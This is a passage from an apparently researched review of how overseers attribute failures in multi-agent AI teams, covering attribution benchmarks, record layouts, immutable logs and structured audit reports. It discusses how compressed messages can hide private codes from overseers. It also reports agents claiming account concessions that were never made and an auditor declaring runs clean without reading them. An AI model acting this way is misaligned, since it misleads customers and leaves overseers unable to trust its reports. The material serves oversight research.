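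But a limit also gives agents a reason to compress their messages, and perfectly compressed data look like noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. Codebreakers look for regular patterns, which compression removes to save space. If a reader can guess each next bit of a message correctly 90% of the time, each bit carries only about 0.47 bits of information, so a better code could shorten the message by roughly half. Once no code can shorten it further, the reader can guess the next bit correctly only half the time.

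Today's agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language, because they learned from human text. Hobson's concern would become more serious if developers trained a team to finish tasks with very short messages and rewarded only the result. Compact codes can help agents. In Chu and Shen's table experiment, such a code made it possible to fit a whole table into a message that would otherwise have been too short.

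The pressure comes from limiting the length of messages, though, and an overseer can limit the number of channels while still allowing long messages. The refund team, for example, could have five channels and long tickets in plain language. The harness could also require fields with a fixed set of permitted values, such as "cents" or "dollars", which leave little room for a private code.

### Finding the agent and the step

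Research on failure attribution tests one part of legibility by giving an investigator the record of a failed run and asking them to name the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusted to the correction.

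In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ is the same run after someone corrects agent i's action at step t. Agent i's mistake at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one determines which agent is responsible. When coder A misreads the 30-day limit as 14, correcting that step would fix the website, so coder A is responsible even though the reviewer could also have caught the error.

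The definition works less well for rules that no single agent can see being broken. In Ma and colleagues' payment example, a customer received $65 in five payments, although the cap was $40. Cancelling any one payment would still leave at least $45, so one correction is enough only if later agents also pay less. Naming one agent would also distract from the real fault, which was that nothing added up the payments.

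Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 agent teams in a dataset called Who&When, and three experts on AI agents labelled each failure with the agent and step at fault. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When an agent had searched the web, the experts sometimes had to visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Language models did poorly at the same task in 2025, with best results of 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

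### How accurate the automated investigators are now

Accuracy has improved a good deal since then. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, compared eight methods on 1,228 failed runs, using the same underlying model for all of them. None of the methods had access to the correct answer to the team's task. Their own method did best on average, naming the right agent in 66.8% of cases and the right step in 57.6%, with each of five sets of runs counting equally:

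| Teams | Source of the failure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Automatically generated teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Magentic-One | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN, whose agents debate | Planted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| MetaGPT, whose agents work in a line | Planted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

The planted failures come from a larger benchmark called Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers insert an error into a successful run and keep the run only if it then fails, so they know what caused the failure. Natural failures have less certain labels, but they are closer to what an overseer would have to investigate.

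For the same framework, Magentic-One, the method found the right step in 81% of planted failures and 31% of natural ones. The tasks also differ, but planted errors seem easier to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that reads each step's reasoning separately identifies the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's other agent systems, without following how the failure developed. Guo and colleagues also found that Magentic-One's progress records revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs, and they removed those records before testing.

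*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum. This could mean that a single agent is easier to follow than a team, or only that planted errors stand out more in those runs.

A method can also score well because of where the labels fall. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the run. Most of those failures are omissions, in which a customer-service agent gives up, and by convention the label then goes near the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures to look for an action that made success impossible, and found such an action in only 66 of them. On failures where they confirmed such an action, the last-step rule did hardly better than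 chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that doesn't read the run. A comparison of team structures would need the same correction, because the position of the blamed step may be more predictable in a chain than in an open discussion.

The table doesn't establish which structure is easier to follow. Guo and colleagues' method did better on MetaGPT's line of agents than on DyLAN's debates, but a simpler method, which reads the whole record at once, identified the right agent in 59.9% of the DyLAN runs and 46.9% of the MetaGPT runs. The tasks and the number of steps also differed between the two systems.

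With error rates this high, an automated investigator can suggest where to look, but a company shouldn't rely on its answer alone to blame an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing the investigator's answer as a proposal, separately from the attribution that a person signs. It also recommends ruling out a faulty test or environment before blaming an agent.

### Rearranging the record

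An overseer can make a record easier to follow without changing what the agents see. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave models the same failed runs in different layouts. For the simplest layout, software grouped consecutive steps by the same agent and left the content unchanged. This raised how often the models identified the step that caused the failure, from 20.6% to 48.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 19.8% to 45.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The stronger Claude Opus 5 improved only from 46.4% to 48.8%, or three more correct answers in 125 runs, and it named the right agent slightly less often.

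The researchers then had a model turn each record into a graph. Each node summarizes what an agent received and produced, and each link marks an earlier result that a later agent reused. Opus 5 reached 55.2% when it could follow these links backwards and check them against the original record. The same method reached only 29.3% on the natural failures of Magentic-One.

These results weaken the case for restricting what agents can see in order to help readers. If the refund team shares everything, software can still sort and link the common log after the run, and no agent has to work with less information. A reporting line does have the advantage that the harness records which agent received which ticket. With a common log, someone has to infer the links, because an agent that can read an entry may not have used it.

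Links show where information came from, but not whether the next agent used it correctly. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly finds that, of all US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart, but the next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy. The link between the two steps would look the same if the agent had read it correctly. Guo and colleagues therefore select the handoffs that later decisions probably depended on. A model then judges, for each handoff, whether the recipient used the information faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an earlier error or repaired one.

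Adding these judgements to the links improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on four sets of runs, though the largest gain was only two runs out of 58. The method also checked only 13% to 23% as many handoffs as a version that checked every possible pair, and did at least as well on three sets. An overseer may therefore learn more by reading a few important handoffs closely than by reading everything. A flawed handoff still isn't proof of responsibility. In natural failures, a decision that followed a flawed handoff was the decisive step 11.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for other decisions.

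### Findings that someone can check

Ma and colleagues tested whether an automated auditor's findings can be traced to evidence in the record. The auditing agent from their repair experiments read 100 new runs from the simulated workplaces, and 44 of these runs contained the failure under study. The agent had to fill in a structured report naming the handoff where the failure arose, how it spread, and the harm that resulted. Each claim needed a reference to a recorded step and an exact quotation. Software could locate all the evidence for 80 of the agent's 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received a short prompt and wrote free text.

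The structured report made the findings easier to look up, but it didn't help the model find more failures, since both versions reported a risk in all 44 runs. Part of this advantage was built into the experiment, because only the structured version had special search tools, a required citation format and a check before submission. The free-text findings also averaged more than ten quotations each, which a person could have searched for in the record. A working citation proves only that the quoted text exists, so someone still has to judge whether it supports the finding.

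A correctly formatted report doesn't prove that the auditor did any work, either. With Grok 4.20 Reasoning as the auditor, 97 of 100 reports followed the required format, but the model flagged only 18 of the 44 failures. The log of its actions shows that it missed the others because it requested parts of the record and then declared runs clean before the contents arrived.

In a further experiment, the auditor received a bare graph of the agents, tools and documents, with the time and channel of each interaction. It used 21.9% fewer input tokens than an auditor without a graph and finished 26% sooner. Both found all 44 failures, so the experiment could not have shown a gain in accuracy. The bare graph also led to lower token use than versions with summaries and labels added. Because the audited runs were the same with and without the graph, the experiment supports giving investigators an index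 of contacts but does not test whether a team with fewer channels is easier to audit.

### A fixed record beneath a changing team

Many frameworks don't record enough to build a complete index. When Ma and colleagues applied their auditor to 100 logs from seven other frameworks, every log had at least one step without a named recipient, so an investigator couldn't tell which agents had seen that message. Records can also name the wrong agent. In one of the simulated workplaces, an agent kept working on a ticket after handing the customer to the billing agent, and the harness recorded its last message under the billing agent's name.

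*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a more consistent format, which labels every step with its session, phase, agent and position. People can then search for one agent's steps or compare several runs. An investigator also needs to know what each agent had in its context, to tell whether a tester ignored the 30-day rule or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides a collection of failed runs that includes these inputs.

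Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, proposes a record that stays the same while the team changes. The harness assembles agents for each task, gives them temporary permissions, and dissolves the team afterwards. Four stores hold the work in progress, a log of accepted events, the approved results, and reviewed lessons for later jobs. Software adds entries to the log, and no agent can change or delete them. Each entry records the agent, the task, the permissions it used, the time, the evidence, and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the input and output. Agents may still send messages, but these just point to records, so no important content exists only in one agent's conversation.

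With such a log, an investigator could find the earliest result containing the 14-day limit, see that coder A had produced it, and identify which version of the refund policy coder A had used. The tester wouldn't have to see any of this, because Zhu gives each agent only the part of the log that its task requires. Supervising agents can read much more and can raise an alarm or stop a task, but they can't change the work. The design therefore keeps a full record for people while limiting what most agents see.

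Zhu acknowledges several limits. The log keeps growing and may expose sensitive data. A hash can show that a file has changed but can't restore a deleted one, so the results need separate backups. The guarantees also fail if an agent can act through a tool or password that the harness doesn't control. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, but doesn't claim that it outperforms other systems. One measure Zhu proposes is the share of important changes that have valid permission and evidence. This would show how complete the record is, but a complete record can still be too long or too technical for people to follow.

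The log also leaves out the agents' private reasoning, so it might show that coder A had read the correct policy without explaining how 30 became 14. Storing the reasoning would help only if coder A had written that step out, and a model can reach an answer without writing out every step. A harness can partly make up for this by requiring coder A to quote the sentence of the policy it relied on. A person could then compare the quotation with coder A's conclusion, though the quotation wouldn't show how coder A reached it.

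### Clear documents that are wrong

*Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI* (LaPosta, 2026) warns that a company can have polished documents and smooth operations without understanding how its agents reach decisions or who is accountable for them. LaPosta calls this organizational illegibility. People in such a company also struggle to undo a bad decision after an incident.

A run in Ma and colleagues' payment experiment shows how this can happen. An agent that had no tool for changing customer accounts closed a ticket with a list of concessions it had "granted", including priority support and a fixed price of $49.99. Another agent told the customer that the priority setting was now on the account. A later ticket described the concessions as confirmed, although the agent had just searched the account's history and found no entries. Nobody had changed the account. Someone who read only the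 tickets could easily have followed the story but would have missed the failed search, which was in the full record.

LaPosta suggests treating repeated disputes, reversals and requests for exceptions as early signs that people have lost track of a workflow. A team would then map how the workflow reaches its decisions, find the gaps, assign owners to them, and update its tests and review gates. LaPosta would judge the result partly by "time-to-explain", or how long people need to explain a decision during an incident. If that time hasn't changed after two rounds, the company should narrow or redesign the workflow.

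The proposal comes without data, and a team can make mistakes without any conflict. The refund team used coder A's mistaken 14-day limit in the code, page and test, so it had nothing to argue about until a customer complained. The time it takes to explain what a team did is a more promising measure, provided that someone also checks whether the explanation is correct. A wrong explanation can be quick too, and the story in the tickets about concessions would have taken only a minute to tell.

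### The missing comparison with human readers

The claim that narrow, written channels help people follow a team is plausible but untested, because none of these studies compares how well people understand a restricted team and one whose agents share everything. Zhang and colleagues' experts read records from many different teams, but never records of the same work done under two arrangements. The later studies mostly tested language models as readers, and their results may not carry over to people. Ma and colleagues' auditor used an average of 280,000 input tokens per run even with the bare graph, far more than a person could process.

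An experiment could run the refund team under both arrangements, with the same models and the same planted mistakes. People who hadn't seen the runs would then explain why a customer was refused on day 20, and the researchers would record how long they took and whether they named the right agent and cause. Each arrangement would need both a raw record and a well-organized one, because otherwise the researchers could mistake the effect of a better layout for the effect of a restriction. Some of the mistakes should be omissions, such as a rule that nobody wrote into a ticket, because readers of a short record might miss those even while finishing sooner and feeling more certain.
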